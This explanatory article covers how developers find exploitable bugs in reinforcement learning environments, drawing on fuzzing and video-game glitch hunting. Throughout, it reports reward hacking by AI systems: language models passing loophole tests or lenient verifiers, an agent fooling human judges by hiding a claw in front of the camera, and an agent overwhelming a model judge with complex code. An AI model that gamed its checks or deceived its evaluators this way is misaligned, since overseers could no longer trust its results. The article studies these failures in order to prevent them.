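# Finding and fixing exploitable bugs in reinforcement learning environments with fuzzing and glitch hunting

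## Environment bugs, fuzzing and glitch hunting

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that earn more reward. It acts inside a second program, the environment, which might be a physics simulator, a video game, or a set of coding problems with a script that marks the answers. Environments have bugs, and agents are good at finding the ones that give them reward. A simulated robot may learn to move by exploiting a collision error instead of walking, and a language model may learn which wrong answers the marking script accepts. These are examples of reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward without doing the intended task.

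Developers want to find these bugs before an agent does, and two older practices have much the same aim. Fuzzing, which comes from software testing and security, means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checking for faults. In glitch hunting, video game players search a game for bugs they can use, often to finish it faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance", and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behavior.

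### How reinforcement learning works

When a simulated robot is learning to walk, the simulator keeps track of a state, in this case the position and speed of every joint. At each step, the agent observes some or all of that state and picks an action, a set of forces to apply at the joints. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a reward, such as the distance covered since the last step. The episode ends when the robot falls or time runs out, and the simulator puts the robot back at the start. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network that turns an observation into probabilities over actions.

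Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise the expected total reward of an episode:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The training algorithm runs a batch of episodes with the current policy, compares the results, and changes the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable. It then repeats this with a new batch. The designers want the agent to walk, but the algorithm optimizes only this sum, which has no term for walking.

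Most environments present themselves to the agent through a standard interface, and any part of the code behind it can contain bugs. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used interface with two main functions, reset and step. Reset puts the simulation in an initial state and begins an episode. Step, which is the only way to move the simulation forward, takes an action, computes the next state, and returns an observation and a reward. It also reports whether the episode has ended and why. Termination means that the agent reached a final state such as a win or a fall, while truncation means that a time limit was reached. This distinction changes what agents learn. If a race terminates after a fixed number of laps, a car that would have crashed just past the finish line loses nothing. If the race is truncated instead, the algorithm estimates the value of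 driving on, and the agent learns to finish more safely. In newer libraries such as *Jaxnasium* (2026), the environment also resets itself when an episode ends. It has to store the last observation separately, because the one it returns already belongs to the next episode.

Only the rules that the program enforces limit an agent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behavior in AI systems, includes an example. Simulated walkers usually have a rule that ends the episode when the torso drops below a certain height. Batra and colleagues removed this rule because they wanted to see as many different gaits as possible. They had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground nearly all the time, but the robot fell over at once and learned to drive itself forward with its hips, torso and hands in the air. The height check had been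 standing in for the understanding of walking that a person would bring to the task.

### Environment bugs and misspecified rewards

One way agents get undeserved reward is through an environment bug, a flaw in the environment's code or data that permits behavior its designers did not intend. In one hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers learned to "surf" across the playground on top of a box because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. An exploit is a sequence of actions, or an output, that uses such a bug to earn reward.

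The other way is reward misspecification, where the code computes the reward exactly as designed, but the design does not express what the designers wanted. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets laid out along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

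In CoastRunners, the targets reappear by design, boats may turn around, and the score adds up correctly, so a tester looking for defects in the code would find none. DeepMind (2020) traced the problem to reward shaping, which means giving some reward on the way to a goal instead of only at the end. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that every state has a fixed number and the shaping reward for a move is the new state's number minus the old state's. Ignoring discounting, an agent that circles back to where it started then earns no net reward from shaping, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave reward again on every lap.

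Cases are better sorted by whether the program departs from what its designers intended or carries out an intention that was itself mistaken. Dharna and colleagues instead sort their anecdotes roughly by whether the flaw is in the reward or in the rest of the environment, but reward code can have bugs too. Developers who train language models on mathematics or programming often use a verifier, a piece of code that checks the model's output and returns a reward. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, describes the kind of math checker that accepts the first number anywhere in a response. If its author meant to check the final answer, the checker has a bug, and calling the reward "misspecified" would obscure that an ordinary code fix will cure it.

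Even with that test, some cases can be hard to classify. Dharna and colleagues describe early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II in which agents learned to move their units out of the area where they could control them. The game's built-in opponent program, a fairly competent player, then took over the units and fought with them. The experimenters changed the boundary logic to prevent the takeover, which makes the problem look like an environment bug. If they had instead penalized the agents for each takeover, the same behavior would have counted as a fault in the reward. Probably nobody had decided in advance what should happen to units that leave the area, so there was no clear intention to check the code against. The distinction still matters in clearer cases. A search for defects has a fair chance of finding the surfing boxes, but it would miss the lagoon exploit unless someone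 had specified that boats must finish the race.

### The fuzzing loop

The simplest fuzzers generate inputs blindly. Coverage-guided fuzzers, which security researchers also call greybox fuzzers, use feedback from coverage, a record of which parts of the program each input reached. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) made the method popular. It tracks edges, the jumps from one block of code to the next. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) credits much of AFL's success to keeping the inputs that discover new edges and discarding the others. The full loop below follows *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing* (Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli, 2025), with details from AFL++, the successor to AFL.

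1. Take an input from the corpus, the pool of inputs that the fuzzer has kept. People usually write the first few by hand. The fuzzer favors short inputs and ones it has not used much.
2. Mutate it. AFL++ has 32 mutators, which do things like flip a random bit, delete a block of bytes, or paste in a block from another input. In its main stage it stacks between 2 and 16 of them.
3. Run the program on the result.
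4. Record the coverage.
5. If the input reached something that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus.
6. If the oracle fires, report the input. The oracle is the rule that decides whether a behavior counts as a fault, and in ordinary fuzzing it is usually just a crash. A person then looks at the report.

The fuzzer picks a starting input, mutates it to make 16 to many thousands of new inputs, then picks another. It continues for millions of runs until it reaches its time limit.

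A toy case shows why keeping inputs helps so much. Suppose a program crashes only when its input begins with four particular bytes, and suppose it checks them one after another, stopping at the first mismatch. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses all four at random succeeds once in $256^4$ tries, or about 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer can take the bytes one at a time. If it changes one random byte of a four-byte input to a random value, it gets the first byte right about once in 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. That input passes the first check, reaches new code and goes into the corpus. Working from there, the fuzzer needs about 1,024 more tries for the second byte, and so on, for a total of around 4,100. (This assumes that it always works from its newest input, which real fuzzers do not do, but the gap is so large that it hardly matters.)

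The fuzzer uses coverage to choose which inputs to build on and the oracle to choose which to report. The input with one correct byte is not a fault, but without it the fuzzer would be back to guessing.

### What glitch hunters do

Video game players have looked for exploitable bugs for decades. Speedrunners compete to finish a game in the shortest possible time, and in "Any%" categories they may use any means to reach the ending, including bugs. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a 45-second run of Super Mario World in which the player positions objects to the exact pixel, so that a chosen address ends up in the game's memory, and then triggers a memory error that sends the console straight to the closing credits. A bug in a game, especially one that players can trigger and use, is called a glitch, and people who look for glitches are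 called glitch hunters, whether or not they also race. Speedrun.com's guide *Glitch Hunting* recommends testing a suspected glitch from a savestate, a stored copy of the game's state that the player can reload after each failed attempt, and sharing failures as well as finds. According to Forward and colleagues, glitch hunters do not typically use fuzzers and rely more on reverse engineering, reports from other players, and a lot of repetition.

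### How far the comparison goes

The parts of the three activities correspond fairly well. A trajectory, in the last row of the table, is the record of an episode's states, actions and rewards.

| Fuzzing a program | Hunting glitches in a game | Testing a reinforcement learning environment |
|---|---|---|
| Input, such as a file | Button presses | Action sequence, or a language model's output |
| Code coverage | Places and situations reached | Visited states |
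| Crash | Behavior that a player can use | Unintended reward |
| Corpus | Savestates and recordings | Saved trajectories |

The parallel between crashes in fuzzing and unintended reward in reinforcement learning is the weakest. A fuzzer can detect a crash through the operating system, but no such signal exists for unintended reward, and a simulator can run without errors while an agent surfs on a box. Visited states are also an imperfect substitute for coverage. A physics simulator hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, so a search that treats every unseen state as new will keep nearly every state it reaches.

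Researchers already fuzz reinforcement learning systems, but mostly to test the agent. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five such methods with random testing in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each input is a starting configuration, which for the driving simulator CARLA is a list of 66 numbers that set the route, the weather, the other vehicles and so on. A "crash" means that the trained agent failed, for example because its car hit something or did not arrive within 200 steps. To make sure the fault lay with the agent, they counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy could complete the task from the same start. That is sensible for testing an agent, but someone testing the environment would want to look through the discarded cases, since a configuration that no policy can handle may well be an environment bug.

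### Training is also a search

Training an agent is a thorough way of searching an environment. The policy tries varied actions much as a fuzzer tries varied inputs, but reward determines which behaviors the search builds on, and no oracle flags bugs. A fuzzer reports a bug and moves on. When the policy finds a bug that increases reward, training makes the behavior that exploits it more probable, so it appears more often in each successive batch of episodes.

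Training can push a model strongly toward exploiting a loophole. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems in environments with known loopholes. In one environment, the model is told that a function named `run_tests()` will evaluate its solution but is never shown the function. The model can write its own `run_tests()`, which the loophole check then runs. A response earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the loophole check. The training method, GRPO, takes each response's reward, subtracts the mean reward of the model's responses to the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

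Suppose a model writes 16 responses to a problem it cannot yet solve. All of them compile, but 15 fail and one passes by using the loophole. The rewards are fifteen 0.5s and one 3.5, with a mean of about 0.69 and a standard deviation of about 0.73. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the exploit a score of +3.9 and each honest failure −0.26. If two of the 16 had used the loophole, each would have scored only +2.6. So on problems the model cannot solve honestly, the update reinforces each exploiting response most strongly when such responses are rarest.

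An exploit has to appear in at least one sampled response before training can reinforce it, and sampling more responses makes that more likely. If one response in a thousand uses the loophole, a group of 16 contains at least one such response about 1.6 percent of the time, and a group of 64 about 6.2 percent. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that sampling more responses per prompt can make hacking start earlier. They define its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. The rate of hacking before training was a poor predictor of onset, and a policy that hacked very little at first could still discover the exploit and amplify it quickly. Finding no hacking in a few hundred responses before training is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem that hacking won't emerge during the run.

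Hacking may not be visible in the reward curve either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the expected reward from a pass-or-fail verifier as $p = p_G + p_H$, where $p_G$ is the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ is the probability of a wrong one that the verifier accepts. If $p_G$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while $p_H$ rises from 0.1 to 0.3, reward climbs from 0.6 to 0.7, and the run looks healthy even though the model is correct less often. Hacking can also spread beyond the environment where the model learned it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models in one environment and then tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. One model, Qwen3-8B, hacked at a rate of 0.03 on HumanEval before reinforcement learning and 0.17 after it.

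The main argument for searching for exploits before training is that an exploit found by a fuzzer can simply be fixed, while one found during training becomes part of the policy, and fixing the environment afterwards does not by itself remove it. It is much less certain that a separate search can find the exploits training would have found with a reasonable amount of effort. Training has an advantage because reward steers it toward the behavior that earns the most.

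## Deciding what counts as an exploit

Most environment bugs never crash the program, so a search for them needs another way to tell right behavior from wrong. Software testers call such a check an oracle, and they call the difficulty of telling right behavior from wrong the oracle problem. The survey *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024) lists a few criteria that suit any program, such as not crashing, but describes finding a general oracle for whether a program does its job as an open problem.

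Crashes can be a tiny fraction of failures. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) fuzzed four physics engines with 10,000 inputs in each of eight settings, and found 5,932 inputs that produced a wrong simulation without a crash and a little over 20 that crashed the engine. Games can also go wrong without crashing. TestFlows' *Testing Super Mario Using a Behavior Model (Part 1)* builds on an earlier system that could explore the game's states on its own but could not check whether the game was behaving correctly in them. It proposes a behavior model, with rules that someone has to write, to work out from the previous frames what the current one should contain.

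*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the task formally. A test case $x$ is a starting state plus a random seed. Running policy $\pi$ from it gives a trajectory, and a criterion $TC$ maps the trajectory to 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure:

$$O(x,\pi) = TC(\mathrm{exec}(x,\pi))$$

That definition is meant for testing agents. In a search for exploits, a 1 would have to mean that the trajectory earned reward through a bug. Nobody knows how to write a general criterion for that, so testers use partial ones.

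### Invariants for a walking robot

An invariant is a condition that should hold at every step, whatever the agent does. Walker2D, a standard training task, is a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. The agent sets six joint torques, each between −1 and 1, every 0.008 seconds. According to Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* page, the robot counts as healthy only while its numbers are finite and its torso stays within set limits of height and angle. With a speed limit and an energy budget added, that makes four invariants:

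1. Every position, angle and velocity is a finite number.
2. The torso's height $z$ and angle $\theta$ satisfy $0.8 \le z \le 2.0$ meters and $|\theta| \le 1$ radian.
3. Forward speed satisfies $|\Delta x / \Delta t| \le v_{\max}$, where the tester picks the limit, say 10 meters per second.
4. Energy satisfies $E_{t+1} - E_t \le W_t + \varepsilon$. The robot's kinetic and potential energy may rise by no more than the work $W_t$ that its motors did during the step, plus a small allowance for numerical error and springy contacts.

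| Behavior or bug | Result |
|---|---|
| Gliding along on the hips | Fails 2 |
| A collision error that flings the robot forward | Fails 4, and 3 if it is fast enough |
| Torques that flip between −1 and 1 at every step | Passes all four |
| Hard foot strikes that the contact model handles badly | Passes all four, unless the contact creates energy |
| One foot with more grip than the other | Passes all four |
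| Survival reward for a robot that has fallen | Passes 1, 3 and 4; fails 2, but so does any fall |

The flipping torques pass because each command is legal by itself. Walker2D penalizes effort by 0.001 times the sum of the squared torques, but with all six motors at full power the penalty is only 0.006 per step, against a reward of 1 for staying healthy. The penalty also depends only on the size of a torque, so a motor that reverses at every step is penalized the same as one that holds steady. The simulated car in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) similarly learned to jump instantly between the limits of its controls. The physics engine did not penalize these jumps, and the car kept making them until the researchers added a penalty for oscillation.

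The foot strikes come from *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021), where legged robots could do well in simulation by hitting the ground hard but then did poorly in reality. The researchers penalized contact forces above a threshold. A tester could add the same threshold as a fifth invariant, but testers tend to add such invariants after someone has already seen the exploit.

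The last two rows are real bugs. In versions 2 to 4 of Walker2D, the left foot had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, and the code gave the survival reward even on steps when the robot was unhealthy. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which announced the fixes, also mentions a penalty for contact forces that had always been 0. At least hundreds of papers had used this family of environments. The four invariants describe motion, so they are poor at finding faults in reward code. Invariants on the reward would be just as easy to write. For example, the survival reward must be 0 whenever the robot is unhealthy, and a penalty that ought to vary should not be 0 in every episode. The uneven friction is harder to catch because nothing looks wrong in any single run.

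### Comparing implementations and policies

Differential testing runs the same input through two programs that ought to agree and reports any disagreement. However, two programs can differ without either being wrong. *Towards the Systematic Testing of Regular Expression Engines* (2026) looked at programs that match patterns in text, half of which use differential testing. These programs support slightly different dialects of the pattern language, which makes their results harder to compare. Of the bugs the researchers reviewed, differential testing found 5.4 percent, while users reported 82.1 percent. Physics engines pose a similar problem because each approximates contact in its own way.

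For a robot simulator, the best second implementation is a real robot. For *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot and a matching simulation. They trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten with speeds spread between 13 and 23 centimeters per second, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation came sixth on the real robot. A drop like that is a good reason to look closely at a policy, but it doesn't prove an exploit, because a simulator can model a motor slightly inaccurately without the policy taking advantage of the error.

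Testers can also compare policies. Kang and colleagues did this with their second policy, $\pi'$, when they decided whether a failure of the tested policy $\pi$ on a configuration $x$ should count:

$$\mathrm{counted}(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi \text{ fails on } x \text{ and } \pi' \text{ succeeds on } x]$$

The second policies were strong, failing 0, 0 and 2.5 percent of random tests in the three environments. The rule discards some genuine failures because $\pi'$ can also fail in solvable configurations, but this loss is tolerable. People testing environments have a worse problem, because $\pi'$ learned in the same program as $\pi$. If $\pi'$ reaches the goal through a bug, a configuration that no policy could solve fairly will count as solvable, so someone has to check how $\pi'$ succeeded.

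*Learning from the Test* (2026) compares rewards instead of successes. It runs the agent and a challenger policy five times each from the same start and flags the start if the challenger earns significantly more reward, using a rank test with a threshold of 0.05. On a one-legged hopping robot in random wind, this flagged 87.8 starts on average, compared with 32.4 for the best earlier method. The method treats each flag as a weakness in the agent. Someone testing the environment would look at the challenger first, because an exploit would also earn much more reward than a competent policy from the same start. Some flags will be due to chance, since a search over 10,000 starts could flag up to about 500 even if the two policies were equally good.

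### Changing the task but not the answer

Metamorphic testing needs only one implementation. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) defines it as checking an expected relation between pairs of executions. The tester needs to know how the two outputs should relate, but not the right output for either run. This is enough to catch the uneven feet. If the tester swaps the two legs' starting angles, speeds and torque commands, the torso should travel as before, because the legs are meant to be identical and swing in the same plane. Because one foot slips more than the other, the two runs would soon diverge.

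Xiao and colleagues used an oracle of this kind. It is based on the rule that, under the same forces, two different starting states should never lead to exactly the same final state. The rule assumes a system without friction, because friction can bring two blocks to rest on the same spot even if they start sliding from different places at different speeds. Walking robots depend on friction, so the rule is of little use for them.

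Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied the idea to language models. Their tasks describe trains and ask for a logical rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. For example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A fair answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models answer only that train0 goes east and train1 goes west, and a verifier that only compares labels accepts this.

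Isomorphic perturbation testing checks the same answer a second time on a copy of the task with new names. Train0 becomes t1, its car becomes c1, and the colors stay the same. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of the original train names now refers to trains that don't exist. An answer that passes on the original but fails on the copy counts as a shortcut.

Across 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took four shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for example that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. The eight models that had apparently not been through reinforcement learning against verifiers took no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that such training causes the behavior, but two of the three Olmo models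 they tested had been through it and took no shortcuts, so it evidently doesn't always have that effect.

Renaming exposes only the shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead list every eastbound train by its full description. That list would still pass after the renaming, even though it captures the pattern no better than a list of names. Catching it would require a different change, such as adding new trains that follow the same rule.

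### When reward pulls away from a stricter measure

A tester can look for an exploit without knowing what it is by tracking the gap between the training reward and a stricter measure of success. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, on a reward with a maximum of 10. In the copy trained on a loose verifier, the loose and strict scores rose together until about step 250. Then the loose score kept climbing while the strict one leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. In the copy trained on the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. When the strict measure is too expensive to use at every step, a tester can apply it to a sample at each checkpoint. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) did this by using GPT-4o to regrade 1,000 answers each time.

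The gap can grow even while the model improves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reserves the term reward hacking for cases where the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls. Suppose correct answers go from 50 to 55 percent of responses, and wrong answers that the verifier accepts go from 10 to 25 percent. The share of accepted answers that are wrong has risen from 17 to 31 percent, but the model is right more often. The leveling-off that Helff and colleagues saw would not quite count as reward hacking by the paper's definition. For finding bugs, though, the growing share is the better signal, because every wrong answer the verifier accepts points to something to fix, whether correctness is rising or falling.

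The method depends on the stricter measure not having the same flaw. Two math checkers that both accept the first number in a response would agree perfectly, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the flaw.

### Reviewing high-reward episodes

Some exploits are found only when somebody watches what the agent does. Dharna and colleagues report that StarCraft agents learned to hand their units over to the built-in opponent program. Rewards were rising, so the researchers thought training was on track until they watched the games. They had no check for this behavior, and probably nobody would have written one.

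Developers can have models do much of the review. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on software repositories, where a model judge read the submissions that had passed the tests and gave zero reward to those it classified as hacks. The developers also looked for nearly identical patches with different grades, and for tasks that no attempt had solved. Other judges then investigated whether the unsolved tasks were hard, poorly specified or broken.

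Agents can learn to fool the people or models that judge them. In an early experiment with human feedback, an agent was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated claw. The people judging it saw the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language model agents, reports a similar problem with a model judge. When the benchmark's verifier was used as a reward, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge into accepting wrong results. Adding a style check stopped this.

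Automatic review is also noisy when faults are rare. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites a detector of graphical glitches with 86.8 percent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 6.7 percent on generated data. If one frame in 1,000 had a glitch, the detector would raise about 67 false alarms per 1,000 frames and catch at most one real glitch.

Planting known bugs can show how much an oracle misses. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) put 21 variants of seven kinds of defect into the scoring code of each of three test domains. Its checks caught 56 of the 63 combinations, and six of the other seven were unresolved. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants loopholes for the agent, such as a hidden solution file, and automatically flags any attempt to read it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does something similar with command-line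 tasks. These tests allow a reviewer to be scored against known answers, but a good score may not carry over to loopholes that nobody thought to plant.

### Unforeseen solutions

All these methods assume that someone knows what the environment is supposed to allow. Video game players have argued over this for years. In *A Practiced Practice* (2014), Scully-Blaker separates implicit rules, which players assume because the game's world seems complete, from explicit rules, which the code enforces. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, players assume that the hero can't pass through closed doors. But he can pass through the Door of Time if the player first uses a well-timed side hop to push him slightly into the wall, and this skips three dungeons. Scully-Blaker does not consider this cheating, because "explicit rules cannot be broken".

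A reinforcement learning agent is in much the same position as the speedrunner. For a tester, however, treating the code as the rulebook would mean that no environment has ever had a bug. Ricksand points out in *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly* (2021) that cheat codes are part of a game's code too, and speedrunners ban them. Implicit rules are also hard to apply, because it isn't clear whose assumptions count. Ocarina of Time, for example, has a whole dungeon full of solid-looking walls that the player must walk through.

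Ricksand prefers the YouTuber EZScape's distinction between a glitch, which is an unintended mechanic, and an "exploit", which is an intended mechanic with an unintended result. An example of an exploit in this narrower sense is letting the hero die to reappear closer to the next goal. The CoastRunners lagoon would also qualify, even though it involves no environment bug.

Designers have good reason to be lenient toward surprising behavior. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, on the fifth line of the board, although convention allowed that type of move only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who led the project, recalled that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move helped win the game, and players now accept the idea. An oracle that flags anything an expert wouldn't do would have flagged this move. However, the philosopher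 C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can share a game because they obey its rules and implicit norms. Benchmarks also need agents to follow common rules and norms, since scores are hard to compare if one agent walked and another slid.

Asking what the environment is for helps decide whether a behavior is an exploit. The rules of Go define the whole task, so a legal winning move can't be an exploit. A physics simulator usually stands in for a real system, so a behavior that wouldn't work in reality, such as surfing on a box, can count as one. But physical realism doesn't settle every case. A real robot might well be able to glide along on its hips. A designer who wanted it to walk would consider this a failure, but it was a useful result for the researchers who removed the height check, because they were collecting unusual gaits.

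Speedrunners have largely given up on finding a general definition of a glitch. For the "glitchless" category of Ocarina of Time, they vote on individual techniques and publish a list of which ones they allow and ban. Environment designers could keep a similar list, with a place for behavior that is correct but surprising. They should decide whether a behavior is an exploit before they patch it, because the patch removes the behavior whether or not it is one, and a designer who patches first may never find out that the behavior was a good idea.

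### Would a complete oracle be the right reward?

It might seem that the whole project is circular. Suppose an oracle flagged every episode that earned its reward unfairly and no others. Developers could then train on

$$R^*(\tau) = R(\tau)\,(1 - O(\tau))$$

which pays nothing for an exploit, and they would have no need to search for bugs. Writing such an oracle must therefore be about as hard as writing a correct reward, which is what the developers failed to do in the first place.

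An oracle used for testing can be incomplete. A reward has to grade every episode, but the oracle only has to flag some that are worth reviewing. The energy invariant, for example, is a single inequality. It doesn't distinguish walking from standing still, so it would be useless as a reward, but it detects when a collision error throws a robot across the floor. Reviewing episodes by hand is also more practical for testing. At one minute per episode, a person can review the 200 highest-scoring ones in an afternoon, but grading a million training episodes would take about eight years of full-time work.

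Keeping a check out of the reward also helps the check stay reliable. The judge in Gaia2 failed when it supplied the reward, because training then favored any behavior it wrongly accepted. When a check never affects reward, training doesn't directly favor behavior that evades it. But if developers keep patching until the check flags nothing, any exploits that remain will be ones it can't detect.

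Some checks belong in the reward. Renaming the trains takes little compute and is exact, and training on the renamed version removed the shortcut. But once developers train on a check, they can no longer use it as an independent warning. A model that learned to list trains by their full descriptions would score well on both the loose and the strict verifier, so the gap between them would stay at zero.

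## Where to look first: what recorded game glitches show

A tester who can recognize an exploit still has to decide which parts of the environment to search first. Knowing which kinds of bug are common would help, but accounts of reinforcement learning exploits are mostly anecdotes. Video game players, however, have kept lists of glitches for decades. A platform game, in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles, also works much like a physics simulator. A body moves through a space, the program checks for collisions many times a second, and the level resets after a failure.

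### 237 glitches in four Mario games

Forward and colleagues took 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia. The glitches come from three two-dimensional Nintendo games and one three-dimensional game, Super Mario 64. The researchers reproduced all but three of the glitches in the 2D games themselves. They lacked the skill to reproduce those in Super Mario 64, so they relied on players' videos.

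For each glitch, the researchers looked for the programming weakness behind it. They started from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of software weaknesses, and created a new class when nothing in the catalog fitted. They sorted the resulting 32 classes into the broader groups of an older scheme called the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, which has eight groups despite its name. Two of these groups stayed empty.

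| Group | Super Mario Bros. (1985) | Super Mario Bros. 3 (1988) | Super Mario World (1990) | Super Mario 64 (1996) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
| Mishandled odd situations | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Input validation | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
| Code quality | 2 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 9 (25%) | 5 (4%) | 21 (9%) |
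| Level layout | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (14%) | 20 (8%) |
| Misused functions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0%) |
| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

Time-and-state faults arise when a program acts on out-of-date information or does things in the wrong order. Incomplete cleanup was the most common single weakness in the study, with 32 glitches. In Super Mario Bros., if a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in level 5-2, he restarts the level still climbing, even though there is no vine. In Super Mario Bros. 3, a player who uses a warp whistle while on a boat can walk on the sea after arriving, presumably because the game never cleared the setting that let Mario cross water.

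Input-validation faults include numbers that go out of range and reads past the end of a block of memory. In Super Mario Bros., for example, a player with 128 lives who loses one gets a "game over". These faults fell from 16 glitches in Super Mario Bros. (1985), half of its total, to 6 in Super Mario 64 (1996), or 5 percent. They became fewer even though a reconstruction of Super Mario 64's code has over 600,000 lines, compared with just over 8,000 for Super Mario Bros. Forward and colleagues suggest that experience and better programming tools prevented simple mistakes, while larger games had more state to get wrong. The text of their paper puts the overall share of input-validation faults at a third, but the counts in its table give 18 percent.

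Seven of the classes were new, and together they cover 58 glitches, about a quarter of the total:

- Bad boundary definition (20 glitches): the layout of a level lets the player into places that should be out of reach. Sixteen of these were in Super Mario 64.
- Correct but surprising behavior (14): the game does what its programming intends, but the result is odd.
- Entity limit (9): the game tries to load more objects than it has room for, so an enemy may be invisible or a power-up may vanish.
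- State exit too early (5): an object leaves a change of state before the change is complete.
- Incorrectly shared behavior (5): two objects act alike when they should differ, such as a flying bullet that behaves like a lift.
- Improper correction of illegal state (3): the game tries to repair an error and creates another.
- Failure to appropriately recheck condition (2): the game should repeat a check when objects interact, but doesn't.

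Most of these glitch classes resemble bugs in ordinary software. Bad boundaries are the exception, because few programs move a body around a space. Simulators do, so this class is more relevant to them than much of the CWE.

Earlier catalogs cover more games but go less deeply into causes. *What went wrong* (2010), by Lewis and colleagues, sorts bugs by how they appear to the player, drawing mainly on gameplay videos and articles about players' complaints. *We'll Fix It in Post* (2021), which looked at the fixes listed in developers' update notes, found that this taxonomy missed subtler bugs. In 2007 Bainbridge and Bainbridge categorized 751 glitches from 155 games and gave causes for 580, but with only ten codes, one of which was "bad code". The 2007 and 2010 catalogs each have a category resembling bad boundaries and another for games that respond strangely to unusual situations, which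 is some evidence that these two kinds of fault are not specific to Mario.

### Four glitches step by step

The wall jump in Super Mario Bros. lets Mario jump again in midair by touching a wall. It depends on the order in which the game updates things:

1. Mario jumps at a wall. The game moves him according to his speed without first checking what is in the way, so he ends up a pixel or more inside the wall.
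2. The game checks whether there is a solid block under his feet. The wall is a stack of separate blocks, each 16 pixels high with its own top surface. If his feet are level with one of these surfaces, he counts as standing.
3. The player presses the jump button, and the game starts a jump.
4. The game pushes Mario out of the wall, but he is already jumping.

TASVideos, a site for speedruns that players program frame by frame, similarly explains that the game checks for a floor even while it is ejecting Mario from a wall. If it finished ejecting him first, he would have nothing to jump from. A simulator with the same fault might let a robot push off from a wall it was briefly overlapping.

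The rabbit clip in Super Mario 64 works because the game checks Mario's position before moving him but not after. The player picks up a rabbit called MIPS and backs Mario against a wall or door, and the game confirms that he is in bounds. When he puts the rabbit down, the game shifts him a few pixels backward, because the model of Mario holding the rabbit is bigger than the model of Mario alone. Without a second check, he can slip through doors that should still be locked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, and Forward and colleagues found 17 such faults in the game.

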